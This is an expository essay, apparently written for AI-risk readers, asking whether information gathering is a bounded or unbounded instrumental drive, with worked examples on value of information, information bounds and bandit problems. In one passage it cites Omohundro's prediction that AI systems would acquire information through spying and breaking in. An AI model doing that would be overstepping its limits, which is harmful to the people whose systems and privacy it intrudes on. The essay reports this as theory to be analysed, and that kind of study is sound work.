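# Is information acquisition a bounded or an unbounded instrumental drive?

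## Information as an instrumental goal, and what "bounded" could mean

Some writers on artificial intelligence expect almost any capable agent to share a handful of aims, whatever its other goals, and acquiring information is one of them. An agent here is anything that chooses actions for their outcomes, such as a person, a firm, a chess program, or a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than its makers. Agents that know more tend to choose better, so even an agent that doesn't value knowledge for its own sake has a reason to gather some. That reason might disappear once the agent knows everything relevant to its choices, or it might last as long as the agent has anything left to do.

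A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because doing so helps to achieve a final goal. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI risk, gives the example of a person who donates to an organisation that helps the poor. The donor's final goal is that people be better off. If the money turned out to help nobody, the donor would stop donating but keep the same final goal. Every instrumental goal is conditional in this way, so it makes sense to ask whether an agent could ever finish gathering information.

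Some instrumental goals are useful to nearly everyone. Money, for example, helps most people, even though they want very different things from life. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) turned this observation into the "instrumental convergence thesis". It holds that achieving any of several "convergent instrumental goals" would make an agent more likely to succeed across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The thesis is not about all goals or all situations, and it leaves open how much of each thing an agent has reason to get.

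### Expected utility and bits

Saying that information helps an agent requires an account of choosing well, and the standard one is expected utility. The agent gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, according to how much it values that outcome. For each action, it multiplies the utility of every outcome by the probability that the action will lead there, adds up the products, and takes the action with the highest total. Suppose an agent's utility equals the pounds it receives, and it gets £10 for calling a fair coin toss correctly and nothing for a wrong call. Either call has an expected utility of £5, but an agent that has already seen how the coin landed can expect £10. The value of information is the difference between the expected utility of deciding well with it and without it, which here is £5.

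*AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, gives one reason to expect an advanced AI to choose by expected utility. An agent whose preferences do not fit that pattern can be exploited. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore drives in circles, wasting time and energy. An agent able to examine its own design would have an incentive to remove such faults before anyone exploited them. Bostrom is more reserved, because an agent that expects to meet no clever bookmakers, or that has a policy of never betting, loses little by having a few incoherent beliefs and saves the effort of correcting them. On his view, an agent has reason to improve its beliefs only where the benefit outweighs the effort, and the same will turn out to be true of acquiring new ones.

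How much information an agent has is a separate matter from what the information is worth, and it has its own unit. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, such as how a fair coin landed. The uncertainty in a quantity before anyone looks is its entropy, which for possible outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

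For a fair coin this gives 1 bit. For a bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten it gives about 0.47 bits, because the result is rarely a surprise. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero, so looking at it provides no information. Often an agent can observe only something related to the quantity it cares about. Suppose a friend looks at the fair coin and reports the result, but gets it wrong one time in ten. The report leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so it removes 0.53 bits. This reduction is the mutual information between the report and the coin.

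The value of information is not proportional to the number of bits it contains. The friend's report raises the agent's expected winnings from £5 to £9, so a little over half of the information provides four fifths of the gain from looking at the coin. If the prize were £10,000, looking at the coin would be worth £5,000, but it would still provide only one bit. The results of a thousand coin tosses that nobody has bet on contain a thousand bits, but they are worth nothing to an agent with no other use for them. Information is decision-relevant when something it could reveal would change what the agent does, and no result of those tosses would.

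### What Omohundro and Bostrom claim

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) did much to popularise the idea that AI systems would acquire aims nobody gave them. Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The first ones he lists are to model their own operation and to improve themselves, so the first information drive in this literature is a drive towards self-knowledge. He reasoned that a system that alters its own software alters its entire future, for better if the change makes it learn faster and for worse if the change subtly shifts its goals, so it should study itself closely before making any changes.

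Knowledge of the outside world entered the discussion more gradually. In the talk, Omohundro listed the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter, but not information. Five years later, in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he wrote that systems will also be motivated to acquire information through trade, spying, breaking in, and better sensors. His running example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good opponents. Such a robot would seek money, partly to buy chess books and hire chess tutors. AISafety.info now lists information as a useful resource, alongside money and influence.

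The same 2013 essay contains a principle that limits the drive, although Omohundro does not present it as a limit. Under his "resource balance principle", a system should divide its resources among its parts so that the last unit spent on each adds the same amount to expected utility. If one more camera would add less than one more motor, the system should build the motor. Omohundro applies this to the hardware for sense organs and the storage for memories. So at any given moment, such an agent gathers information only until its effort would be better used elsewhere. The total amount it gathers may never stop growing, though, because an agent that keeps gaining resources can add more cameras every year and still keep the balance.

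Bostrom objects to the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, like those people sometimes resist with willpower. Filling out tax returns is useful for a great many human purposes, but nobody would say that people have a drive to do it. The word has stuck because it is short, but it is best read as describing what is useful for many goals, whether or not there is any urge to pursue it.

He discusses information only briefly, in a passage on cognitive enhancement. He argues that better reasoning makes for better decisions and that agents will, for similar reasons, tend to value "many kinds of information". He then qualifies this claim at greater length. In formal models, he notes, the value of information is never negative, and information has zero value to an agent that knows the information will never affect its decisions. He adds that these models rest on assumptions that often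 fail in practice, for instance that the agent does not value knowledge for its own sake and that other agents cannot see into its mind. An agent that others can read may do better by remaining ignorant, if ignorance makes its promises or threats more believable.

An agent may also have practical reasons to learn less. If it can get reliable expert advice, it may need little knowledge of its own. Learning takes time and effort, and the resulting knowledge takes up storage and processing. Bostrom illustrates the point with the larva of the sea squirt, a marine animal that swims about until it finds a suitable rock and then attaches itself there permanently. It then has less need for complex information processing, and it digests part of its own brain. Natural selection produced this behavior, not reasoning by the animal, but the same trade-off applies. The larva faces one large decision, where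 to live, and nearly everything its brain can find out bears on that decision. After that, the brain still uses resources but provides little benefit.

Bostrom does not think the need for information always runs out. He holds that an agent with fairly unbounded final goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence would put a very high instrumental value on cognitive enhancement. He also imagines a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet. Even this agent, he says, would have reason to harvest resources from the rest of the cosmos, in part to build computers that could calculate better ways of using the planet. Because further resources would keep getting easier to obtain, the process "might well continue indefinitely", despite steeply declining returns. Such calculation works out the consequences of what the agent already knows. *Will artificial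 agents pursue power by default?* (2025), a formal study of instrumental convergence, counts this as acquiring information, because its definition covers both collecting new evidence and improving one's own mind to extract more from existing evidence. On that broad definition, Bostrom's paper contains an example of a drive that stops, in the sea squirt, and of one that goes on, in the superintelligence that cares only about its planet.

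### Curiosity

An agent can seek information as an instrumental goal without being curious. In humans the two motives are hard to separate, because people investigate things largely out of curiosity. Schmidhuber (2010), writing on intrinsic motivation in learning machines, describes a baby that has no immediate need to satisfy, such as thirst, but still moves its eyes, fingers and tongue to see what will happen. These experiments are useful because the baby will later have to avoid hunger and heat in a world it does not yet understand, but nothing suggests that the baby has this purpose in mind.

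In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book on the dangers of superintelligence, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI could seek information without taking delight in discovery. It could estimate how useful a piece of information would be and pursue it if the estimate justified the effort. They therefore reject the inference that an AI without this delight would never find anything out, or that a sufficiently intelligent one would have to give itself the feeling, as a false dilemma between delight in discovery and a total lack of interest in learning.

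The hard case for this proposal is information whose use nobody could have foreseen. If a person notices an odd patch of dirt, digs for no particular reason, and finds treasure, it is hard to see how a calculation could have justified digging. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that human curiosity is already selective in such cases. People are very curious about a strange squawking in the bathroom, a little curious about a discoloured patch of ground, and not at all curious about waking up to find their hand still attached to their wrist. Evolution tuned these responses to what had tended to be useful. A different sort of mind could review past lucky discoveries, recognise that some information proves valuable later for reasons that are not obvious now, and adopt a policy: always investigate squawking, investigate discoloured ground when doing so takes little effort, and revise the policy as results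 come in. Textbooks define the value of information by adding up the benefits of particular answers to a particular question. The policy extends this idea to whole classes of question, using the probability that something in the class will prove useful.

They think the calculation would also do the job better. People were long content to explain lightning as Thor's anger, and students today often find the physics of lightning dull, though it is far more useful. For an agent that already investigates whatever is worth investigating, an added pleasure in discovery would be like a drug that made a driver enjoy opening the car door. The drug would not improve the driving, and the driver might keep opening and shutting the door instead of driving.

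This seems right as a claim about what is possible, but it is weaker as a prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares call the calculation the most likely outcome for a superintelligence, but they don't call it guaranteed. A language model might finish training with some instrumental strategies mixed into its final values, as happened to humans, and a system rewarded early on for exploring might keep wanting to explore. Estimating the value of information also takes effort, so a mind with little computing power to spare may do better with a crude urge to seek information than with a careful estimate. This is presumably one reason animals have the urge.

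Whether an agent values information for its own sake or only as a means matters to whether its drive to acquire it is bounded. While there are still decisions to make, the two kinds of agent can behave in much the same way, and both may investigate anomalies that have no evident use. They differ once no decisions remain. An agent that values discovery for its own sake has the same reason to continue as before, and whether its drive has a limit depends on how its designers or its training specified it. Much the same is true of a machine whose final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi, one of Bostrom's examples, because each new digit is part of the goal itself. An agent that gathers information only as a means has no such reason to continue. Whether its need for information has a limit depends on its final goal, its situation and the resources that learning takes.

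### Two answers, and four things to measure

The first answer is that the need for information saturates. Only so many facts bear on an agent's decisions, and once the agent knows them well enough, further information is worth nothing, or at least less than the resources needed to get it. The second answer is that there is always more worth learning. A goal such as making as many paperclips as possible always leaves room to do better, the world changes and old knowledge goes out of date, and an agent can seldom be certain that a given fact will never matter. This uncertainty somewhat weakens Bostrom's remark about zero value, which concerns information the agent *knows* will never affect a decision. If the agent only thinks so, the information may still have some small positive value.

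By Good's theorem, the best-known mathematical result in the area, free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* derives the claim that information acquisition is a convergent instrumental goal from closely related propositions. But the value of information can still be zero, so the theorem doesn't favour either a bounded or an unbounded drive.

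Part of the disagreement comes from the word "bounded". Suppose the most useful fact an agent could learn is worth £64 to it, the next £32, the next £16, halving each time without end. There is always another fact worth learning, but their total value never reaches £128. Whether the drive is bounded therefore depends on whether one means the number of facts or their combined value. If each fact costs £1.50, the agent will buy the sixth, worth £2, but not the seventh, worth £1. If the price also halves each time, the agent never stops buying, which is the situation Bostrom described when he set falling costs against declining returns.

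There are four ways to measure the drive. *Worth* is the total value an agent gains from information over its horizon, which extends as far into the future as its goal gives it reason to act. *Amount* is the total number of bits worth acquiring. *Rate* is the number of bits the agent needs in each period. *Resource use* is the total resources the agent uses to acquire information. The drive is bounded on one of these measures if that measure will never exceed some finite figure, however long the agent runs.

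Imagine that a baker plans to open her shop every morning for ever, since a finite career would put a ceiling on every quantity in this example and hide the differences between them. Her new oven runs too hot by one of eight equally likely amounts, so she lacks three bits of information about it. She spends £6 on a few test loaves to learn the amount, and from then on saves £5 of burnt bread a day. The information never exceeds three bits, its cost stays at £6, and the rate at which she acquires it drops to zero after the first weekend, but its total value grows by £5 every day without limit.

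She also wants to know each morning whether it will rain, because rain keeps customers at home. If each day has a 50% chance of rain, regardless of the previous day's weather, the forecast gives her one bit a day. It might save her an average of £4 a day in unsold bread and cost 10p a day. The rate at which she gets information is bounded at one bit a day, but the total information, its value and its cost all grow for as long as she bakes.

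Small changes to the story affect which quantities are bounded. If the baker cares slightly less about the future, so that each day's savings count for 0.1 per cent less than the previous day's, all the forecasts she will ever buy are worth at most £4,000 to her. She still buys one every morning, because a forecast worth £4 costs 10p, so she acquires an unlimited amount of information with a bounded total value. If instead the price of a forecast halves every year, she spends £36.50 in the first year and at most £73 in total, for an unlimited number of bits. And if she opens another shop each year, in another town with its own weather, the rate at which she acquires information has no ceiling either.

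Which measure matters depends on the concern. If the concern is that an information-seeking machine would take resources away from other people, the relevant measure is the resources it uses to gather information. An unlimited drive for information may be harmless if each bit takes few enough resources to acquire. If the concern is that the machine would never stop watching, the relevant measure is the rate at which it gathers information, and even a modest rate offers little reassurance. In both cases, proving that the drive is bounded does not show that the bound is low. A machine that had to locate every grain of sand on a beach once would need a limited amount of information, but it might occupy the beach for years.

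## What information is worth in a single decision

A limit is easiest to look for in a single decision, because an agent that chooses only once has no later use for what it learns. Suppose an agent may open one of two boxes, one red and one blue. One box contains £100 and the other is empty, the money is equally likely to be in either, and the agent's utility equals the number of pounds it receives. The agent also has a metal detector that points to the box with the money 80% of the time. The detector's errors are independent, so one wrong reading doesn't make the next more likely to be wrong.

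Without the detector, the agent can only guess, so it expects £50. With one reading, it opens the box the detector points to and expects £80. The value of the reading is the difference, £30.

### The formula and three facts about it

To put this calculation in general form, let s be a possible state of the world, a an action, e a possible result of looking, and U(a, s) the utility of taking action a in state s. P(s | e) is the probability of s once the agent has seen e. The value of the information is then

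V = Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) U(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) U(a, s).

The second half is the ordinary expected utility calculation. The first half repeats that calculation for every result the agent might see, using the probabilities it would have after seeing it, and averages the answers. The two halves differ because an agent that sees the result before acting can choose a different action for each result. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, traces this way of valuing evidence to a 1931 article by the philosopher Janina Hosiasson.

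Three facts follow from the formula. The first is Good's theorem, that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility. The statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known proof in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), although Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that Hosiasson and Frank Ramsey had anticipated it. The proof relies on the agent's freedom to ignore what it learns. Let a₀ be the action it would take without looking. For any result e, the best action given e has at least as high an expected utility as a₀ given e, since a₀ is still available. Averaged over all results, the expected utility of the best action is the expected utility of deciding with the information. The average for a₀ is its expected utility before looking, because the agent's possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each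 is, average out to its present ones. So the first half of the formula is at least as large as the second.

Good's theorem is about expected value, so a single reading can still leave the agent worse off. Suppose the agent would have opened the red box if it had no detector. One time in ten, the money is in the red box but the detector points to the blue one, so the reading costs the agent £100. Four times in ten, the money is in the blue box and the detector points there, so the reading gains it £100. Averaged over all cases, the gains come to £40 and the losses to £10, so the reading is again worth £30.

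Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the proof to uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse in poor light. Pettigrew notes that the result is different for an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, as in the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not carry over to agents whose beliefs are ranges of probability instead of single numbers. The theorem can also fail when the act of looking affects the outcome, for instance because a rival can see that the agent has looked.

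Second, information has positive value if it is decision-relevant, meaning there is some chance of a result that makes another action strictly better than a₀. Otherwise, a₀ is still one of the best actions after every possible result, so the two sides of Good's comparison are equal in every case and on average, and the information is worth zero. The detector is decision-relevant because it might point to the blue box.

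The third fact is that no evidence is worth more than perfect information. An agent that knew the state would take the best action for that state, and no agent can do better. Averaging the utility of these best actions over the states therefore gives the highest expected utility that any evidence could lead to. For the two boxes that figure is £100, so the value of perfect information is £100 − £50 = £50. The agent should pay up to £50 for an answer from someone who saw the money go in, and no amount of detector readings or other evidence could be worth more to it.

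If the stakes of a single decision are finite, the total value of information for that decision has an upper limit. That limit does not determine how much information the agent will gather before approaching it.

### Buying readings

Suppose each reading costs £1 and the agent has to decide in advance how many to buy. Its best policy is to open the box that most readings favour, or either box if the readings are tied.

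| Readings bought | Chance of opening the correct box | Expected prize | Cost | Expected prize less cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | £50.00 | £0 | £50.00 |
| 1 | 0.8 | £80.00 | £1 | £79.00 |
| 2 | 0.8 | £80.00 | £2 | £78.00 |
| 3 | 0.896 | £89.60 | £3 | £86.60 |
| 5 | 0.942 | £94.21 | £5 | £89.21 |
| 7 | 0.967 | £96.67 | £7 | £89.67 |
| 9 | 0.980 | £98.04 | £9 | £89.04 |

The chance of being right with three readings, for example, is the probability that all three are correct (0.512) plus the probability that exactly two are (0.384). A second, fourth or sixth reading adds nothing by itself, so after the first reading the agent should decide whether to buy two more at a time. The sixth and seventh readings together add £2.46 and cost £2, so it buys them. The eighth and ninth would add £1.38 for the same £2, so it stops at seven.

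The agent reaches saturation in this sense, and stops taking readings, well before it is certain. It will open the empty box one time in thirty. Further readings would make that mistake rarer, but not by enough to justify taking them.

The agent would do better if it could pay for readings one at a time. Its best plan would then be to continue until one box led the other by three readings. It would need 4.8 readings on average, open the correct box 98.5% of the time, and expect £93.62 after costs. It wouldn't know in advance how many readings it would take, because contradictory results would prolong the search, but it would almost certainly stop eventually.

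### Why a small amount can be worthless

The second reading contains information but has no value. Suppose the first reading points to the red box, so the agent is 80% confident that the money is there. If the second reading agrees, the agent's confidence rises to 94% and it opens the red box. If the second reading disagrees, its confidence falls to 50%, and it may as well still open the red box. The second reading removes about 0.18 bits of uncertainty on average about where the money is, but neither result gives the agent a reason to act differently.

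In *A Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (1984), the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz argued that, under certain smoothness conditions, the first small amount of information is worth nothing at the margin, and that this is common. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) explains why it can happen. When an agent has a finite number of actions, each is best for a range of beliefs. For example, opening the red box is best whenever the agent is more than 50% confident in red. An agent whose belief is well inside that range has no use for evidence that could only move the belief slightly.

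Suppose the agent is 80% confident in the red box and can now use a different detector once. If this detector is 70% accurate, a reading in favour of blue would lower the agent's confidence to 63%, and it would still open the red box. The detector is therefore worth nothing, and the same is true at any accuracy up to 80%. A detector that is 90% accurate is worth £10, because the agent would follow it whichever way it pointed, and a perfect one is worth £20. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* concludes more generally that, since free information never has negative value, a zero value at the start means that returns must increase somewhere, unless the information is useless throughout. The exception is an agent that begins exactly undecided, as at the start of the example, when even a detector that is right 51% of the time would be worth £1.

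Whether a small amount of information has any value depends on how one measures the amount and on who chooses what the agent learns. Suppose an alarm replaces the second reading. It never sounds when the money is in the red box, and it sounds one time in twenty when the money is in the blue one. For an agent that is 80% confident in red, the alarm has a 1% chance of sounding. When it does, the agent switches boxes and gains £100, so the alarm is worth £1. Yet it provides only about 0.02 bits, far fewer than the worthless second reading. Whitmeyer proves a general version of this contrast. If the agent receives the most useful information of each amount, the first small amount has a positive value, and equal additions never become more valuable as the total grows. If it receives the least useful information of each amount, the first small amount is almost always worthless.

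An agent that values only the next reading will stop after one, because the second is worth nothing on its own. It would then expect £79 after costs instead of £89.67. The second and third readings are worth £9.60 together, but the agent will see this only if it considers them as a pair. An agent may therefore still need more information even when the next piece is worthless by itself.

### Why later readings are worth so little

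The large samples are easier to describe. Moscarini and Smith (2002), in *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, studied an agent that buys n independent readings in advance, and asked how far it remains from the value of perfect information. They found that for large n the gap is approximately

c · ρⁿ / √n.

The constant c depends on the agent's beliefs and payoffs as well as on the readings. The number ρ depends only on the readings and lies between 0 and 1, with lower values meaning that the readings distinguish the possible states better. For a detector that is correct with probability q, ρ = 2√(q(1 − q)), which is 0.8 for the 80% detector (the match is a coincidence) and 0.6 for a 90% detector. Once an agent using the 80% detector has many readings, each further one therefore removes about a fifth of the remaining gap on average. This is because a well-informed agent goes wrong only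 if at least half of its readings are wrong, and the probability of that shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each reading.

In the example, the gap is £20 after one reading, £10.40 after three, £5.79 after five, £3.33 after seven, £1.96 after nine and about 4p after 25.

The exact theorem does not cover detectors with only two possible readings. Moscarini and Smith assume that the strength of the evidence in a reading does not come in equal steps. In this example it does, because a reading for red exactly cancels a reading for blue. That cancelling is also why every even-numbered reading is worthless. With a detector that gave graded readings of the right kind, after enough readings each additional one would have some value, but less than the one before it. For the two boxes, the exponential decline still holds from one pair of readings to the next.

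The result extends to decisions with more than two possible states. When there are many states and the readings easily separate most of them, the value of a large sample depends on the two that are hardest to tell apart, because nearly all the mistakes a well-informed agent still makes come from confusing those two.

The value of each further reading falls exponentially, so demand grows only logarithmically as the price falls. At £1 a reading, the agent buys seven. At 10p it buys 15, at 1p 25, and at a tenth of a penny 35. Raising the prize has the same effect as lowering the price. When the price falls by a factor of a thousand, the agent buys five times as many readings, and its total spending drops from £7 to 3.5p. At low prices, the agent also buys fewer readings if they are more accurate. With a 90% detector at £1 a reading, it would buy three instead of seven.

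If readings are free, however, a strict maximiser with nothing else to do would always have a reason to take another pair, because each further pair makes a mistake slightly less likely. The amount of information it gathers then has no limit, even for a single decision between two boxes, although the total worth of that information never exceeds £50. Any positive price, no matter how low, eventually makes the agent stop.

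### How many bits a choice can use

The agent's choice can reflect at most one bit about where the money is, however many readings the agent takes. More generally, a choice among k actions can use at most log₂ k bits about the world, which is two bits for four boxes and just under ten for a thousand. This is because the mutual information between the state of the world and the agent's action cannot exceed the entropy of the action (how uncertain it is), and that entropy is at most log₂ k, reached when all k actions are equally likely. *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (Belavkin, 2014) gives these inequalities in its review of the work of Ruslan Stratonovich, who developed a theory of the value of information from the mid-1960s onwards.

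Stratonovich defined the value of information for a given number of bits, whereas the formula above defines it for a particular piece of evidence. He looked for the highest expected utility an agent could reach if the mutual information between the state and its action were no greater than that number. This maximum never falls as the number of bits rises, and each extra bit adds no more than the one before. Returns never start at zero and then increase, because the definition assumes that the agent gets the most useful information of each amount, as in Whitmeyer's favourable case.

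Daniel Polani and colleagues introduced the term "relevant information" for the fewest bits that allow a given expected utility. *Don't Believe Everything You Hear; Preserving Relevant Information by Discarding Social Information* (2014) describes it as the least information an agent must obtain to perform at least that well. For the two boxes, an expected prize of £50 requires no information, £80 requires 0.28 bits, £90 requires 0.53 bits and £100 requires the full bit. One reading of the 80% detector provides exactly the 0.28 bits required for £80, so no source with the same number of bits could do better. Seven readings allow an expected prize of £96.67, and raising that to a certain £100 requires another 0.21 bits, about three-quarters of the information required for the first £30 improvement.

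The bound applies to the information the agent uses, but the agent may have to gather far more raw data to extract that information. Seven readings take seven binary digits to record, but the choice based on them contains less than 0.8 bits about the location of the money. The difference can be much greater. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin a thousand times and offers the agent £100 for saying correctly whether the number of heads is even. The agent needs only one bit, but it must see every toss to get it. After 999 tosses its expected prize would still be £50, the same as if it had seen none, and seeing the last would raise it to £100. With a million tosses, the agent would still need only one bit, but it would have to see all million.

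For a similar reason, the number of actions available to an agent does not limit the resources it might use to gather information. If the possible gain were large enough, an agent facing a single yes-or-no decision could justify a very large investigation.

The bound can be high if there are many actions. When an agent chooses a thousand-letter message to send, the number of possible actions k is 26¹⁰⁰⁰, and log₂ k is about 4,700 bits. Adopting a policy, which is a rule that specifies an action for every situation, can also be treated as a single choice. With n situations and m actions in each, there are mⁿ possible policies, so the choice can reflect at most n log₂ m bits about the environment.

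*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) proves that, with n situations and m actions, the best policy contains exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. An environment here is a full list of the probabilities with which each action leads from one situation to another. The proof assumes that the agent can always see which situation it is in, that its goal is to maximise a reward that differs between at least two situations, and that all possible environments are equally likely beforehand. Swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment in which one policy is best into one in which another is best. Every policy is therefore best in an equal share of the possible environments, and learning which one is best narrows them down by a factor of mⁿ. For ten situations and four actions, that gives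 20 bits. A complete description of the same environment would need 360 separate probabilities, each of which could run to any number of decimal places. An agent that had only the best policy would know very little about its environment, but it would have no use for the rest of the description while its goal stayed the same.

The log₂ k bound does not apply when the possible actions form a continuum. Suppose an agent must state an unknown temperature and loses the square of its error. *Value of Information in the Mean-Square Case* (2024) derives the smallest typical error that a given amount of information allows in such problems. If the agent's uncertainty follows a bell curve, each additional bit can at best halve the typical error, which cuts the expected loss to a quarter. Some loss always remains for further bits to reduce, so the number of useful bits is unlimited, but their combined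 value cannot exceed the loss the agent expected at the start.

### Which observations can have value

In practice, an agent has to decide which of many things to look at before it knows exactly how they are related. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a test that uses only a diagram of what affects what. Each node is a quantity, a decision or a source of utility. An arrow from one quantity to another means the first directly affects the second, and an arrow from a quantity to a decision means the agent observes that quantity before deciding.

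To test whether observing X could be of value, one adds an arrow from X to the decision, if there isn't one already. Then one looks for an open path between X and some utility that the decision can affect, treating the decision and the agent's other observations as known. A path may run along arrows in either direction. It is open unless something on it blocks it, which can happen in two ways:

- The path passes through a known quantity that lies between a cause and its effect, or that is a common cause of the quantities on either side of it.
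- The path passes through a common effect of the quantities on either side of it, and the agent knows neither that effect nor anything further downstream of it.

X has no value if every path is blocked, whatever the probabilities and payoffs. If some path is open, X has value for at least one set of probabilities and payoffs consistent with the diagram. Everitt and colleagues gave the first correct proof of this second claim, which implies that no other test based on the diagram alone could correctly rule out more observations.

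Their hypothetical example is a university that uses a model to predict its applicants' grades. In the example, an applicant's race affects which high school they attended, the school affects the quality of their education, and that education affects their grade at university. Gender affects none of these. Under the test, the high school can be worth observing, but gender cannot. Race has no value to a model that already observes the school, because race affects the grade only through the school. If the designers hid the school from the model, race could become worth observing.

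In the two-box example, the location of the money affects both the readings and the prize. While the agent does not know the location, this common cause leaves a path open from a second reading to the prize, so the test does not rule out that the reading is useful. The second reading is worthless only because of the example's particular numbers, which the diagram leaves out. If the agent sees the money directly, the known location blocks the path from every reading to the prize, so no further reading could help.

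The rule for common effects implies that a fact with no value to an agent can become valuable when the agent learns something else. Suppose the detector is only 80% accurate because a fault reverses its reading one time in five, and the agent could find out whether the fault is present. Both the fault and the location of the money affect the reading. Without a reading, knowing whether the fault is present is worth nothing, because the fault is unrelated to where the money is. Once the agent has one reading, the same knowledge is worth £20, because the agent can then work out the location with certainty.

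## Learning about a world that stays the same

An agent that will make many decisions can reuse what it knows, so it has more reason to learn than an agent that chooses only once. But if what it learns stays true, it may eventually know enough to stop learning. Learning is therefore most likely to end in a world with fixed laws. Events in such a world can still vary, as coin tosses do, but their probabilities never change.

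The standard model of this situation is the multi-armed bandit problem. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, trace the name to an imaginary slot machine with several arms, each with its own unknown payout probabilities. The player pulls one arm per round and wants to win as much as possible in total. Lai and Robbins thought a worthier application was clinical trials, in which a doctor has several treatments of unknown effectiveness and a long line of patients. In both cases the agent learns about an option only by choosing it, and so gives up whatever another option would have yielded.

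### Settling on one option

Suppose an agent can play one of two machines in each round. It knows that the left machine pays £1 half the time. The right machine is new, and is equally likely to be good, paying £1 60% of the time, or bad, paying £1 40% of the time. The agent values each round 1% less than the one before, so an income of £1 a round for ever is worth £100 to it. A good machine would earn it an extra 10p a round, which is worth £10. Since there is a 50% chance that the right machine is good, perfect information is worth £5.

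The agent's best plan is to play the right machine until its losses outnumber its wins by six, and then to play the left machine forever. When it switches, it still gives the right machine an 8% chance of being good. But playing the left machine teaches it nothing about the right one, so it never has a reason to go back. If the right machine is bad, the agent always drops it eventually, after 30 plays on average. If the right machine is good, there is still a 9% chance that an unlucky run will make the agent drop it and play the worse machine forever. The plan is worth £3.47 of the possible £5.

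Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, applied this reasoning to a seller choosing among several prices without knowing how well the product will sell at each. He showed that even a seller who follows the best possible policy may never learn which price is best. Two equally rational sellers with identical customers could therefore charge different prices forever.

With several unknown options, the best plan is much harder to find. Commenting in 1979 on work by John Gittins, the statistician Peter Whittle recalled that the problem had exhausted Allied analysts during the war. Gittins had found a way to solve the discounted version one option at a time. For each option, the agent works out the smallest guaranteed income per round that would make it give up the chance to play that option. It then plays the option with the highest figure. In the example, the agent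 expects the right machine to pay 50p a round, but the machine's figure is almost 58p. The difference reflects the value of what the agent might learn, since it can keep playing the machine if it does well and drop it if it does badly.

How much the agent explores depends on its patience:

| Fall in value from one round to the next | Excess of losses at which the agent gives up | Average plays before dropping a bad machine | Chance of dropping a good machine |
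|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 10 | 44% |
| 1% | 6 | 30 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 11 | 55 | 1% |

A more patient agent makes fewer permanent mistakes and needs few extra plays to do so. In this example, making the agent ten times more patient adds only 20 to 25 plays of a bad machine. As long as the agent discounts the future at all, it eventually stops playing the bad machine.

### Trials that never quite end

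Lai and Robbins removed the discounting and asked how often a player must try an inferior arm in T rounds as T grows. They also required the player to do well whatever the true probabilities were, not just on average given its starting beliefs. They measured performance by regret, which is the expected winnings from always playing the best arm minus the player's own expected winnings. For every possible set of probabilities, regret had to grow more slowly than any positive power of T.

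They proved that the expected number of times such a player tries an inferior arm must grow at least as fast as

ln T / D,

where ln is the natural logarithm and D is the divergence between the inferior arm and the best one. For arms that either pay out or don't, with probability p for the inferior arm and q for the best, the divergence is

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The divergence, D, is larger when it takes fewer trials to tell the two arms apart. For success rates of 0.5 and 0.6, D is about 0.0204. The formula gives about 677 trials of the inferior arm in a million rounds, and about 1,354 in a trillion.

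The logarithm comes from the risk of abandoning a good arm after bad luck. If an arm's true success rate is 0.6, the chance that it will perform like a 0.5 arm over n trials is roughly e^(−nD), where D is about 0.02. After 677 trials, that chance is about one in a million. A player with a million rounds left could lose on every one of them by wrongly giving up on the arm, so it needs to reduce the risk to about one in a million. With a million times as many rounds, the risk has to be a million times smaller, which takes another 677 trials.

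If a success pays £1, each trial of the inferior arm costs an average of 10p. Regret over the first million rounds therefore comes to about £68, compared with expected winnings of about £600,000. By the millionth round, the player tries the inferior arm only about once in 20,000 rounds, and by the million millionth, about once in 20 billion. Arms that are harder to tell apart need far more trials. With success rates of 0.59 and 0.6, the formula gives about 66,500 trials in a million rounds, costing £665.

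These figures show how the number of trials grows and are not exact counts. The bound holds only in the long run. *The True Shape of Regret in Bandit Problems* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2016) compares it with the regret of an actual algorithm on six arms with success rates from 0.5% to 5%. Over 2,000 rounds, the formula gives a regret of about 124 successes, but a player that chose arms at random would lose only about 53. In the long run, no player that meets Lai and Robbins's requirement can do better than the bound, and Lai and Robbins also constructed rules that achieve it. Under these rules, the player mostly chooses the arm with the best record but also calculates an optimistic estimate for each of the others. If the player ignores an arm, its estimate slowly rises until the arm is worth another try.

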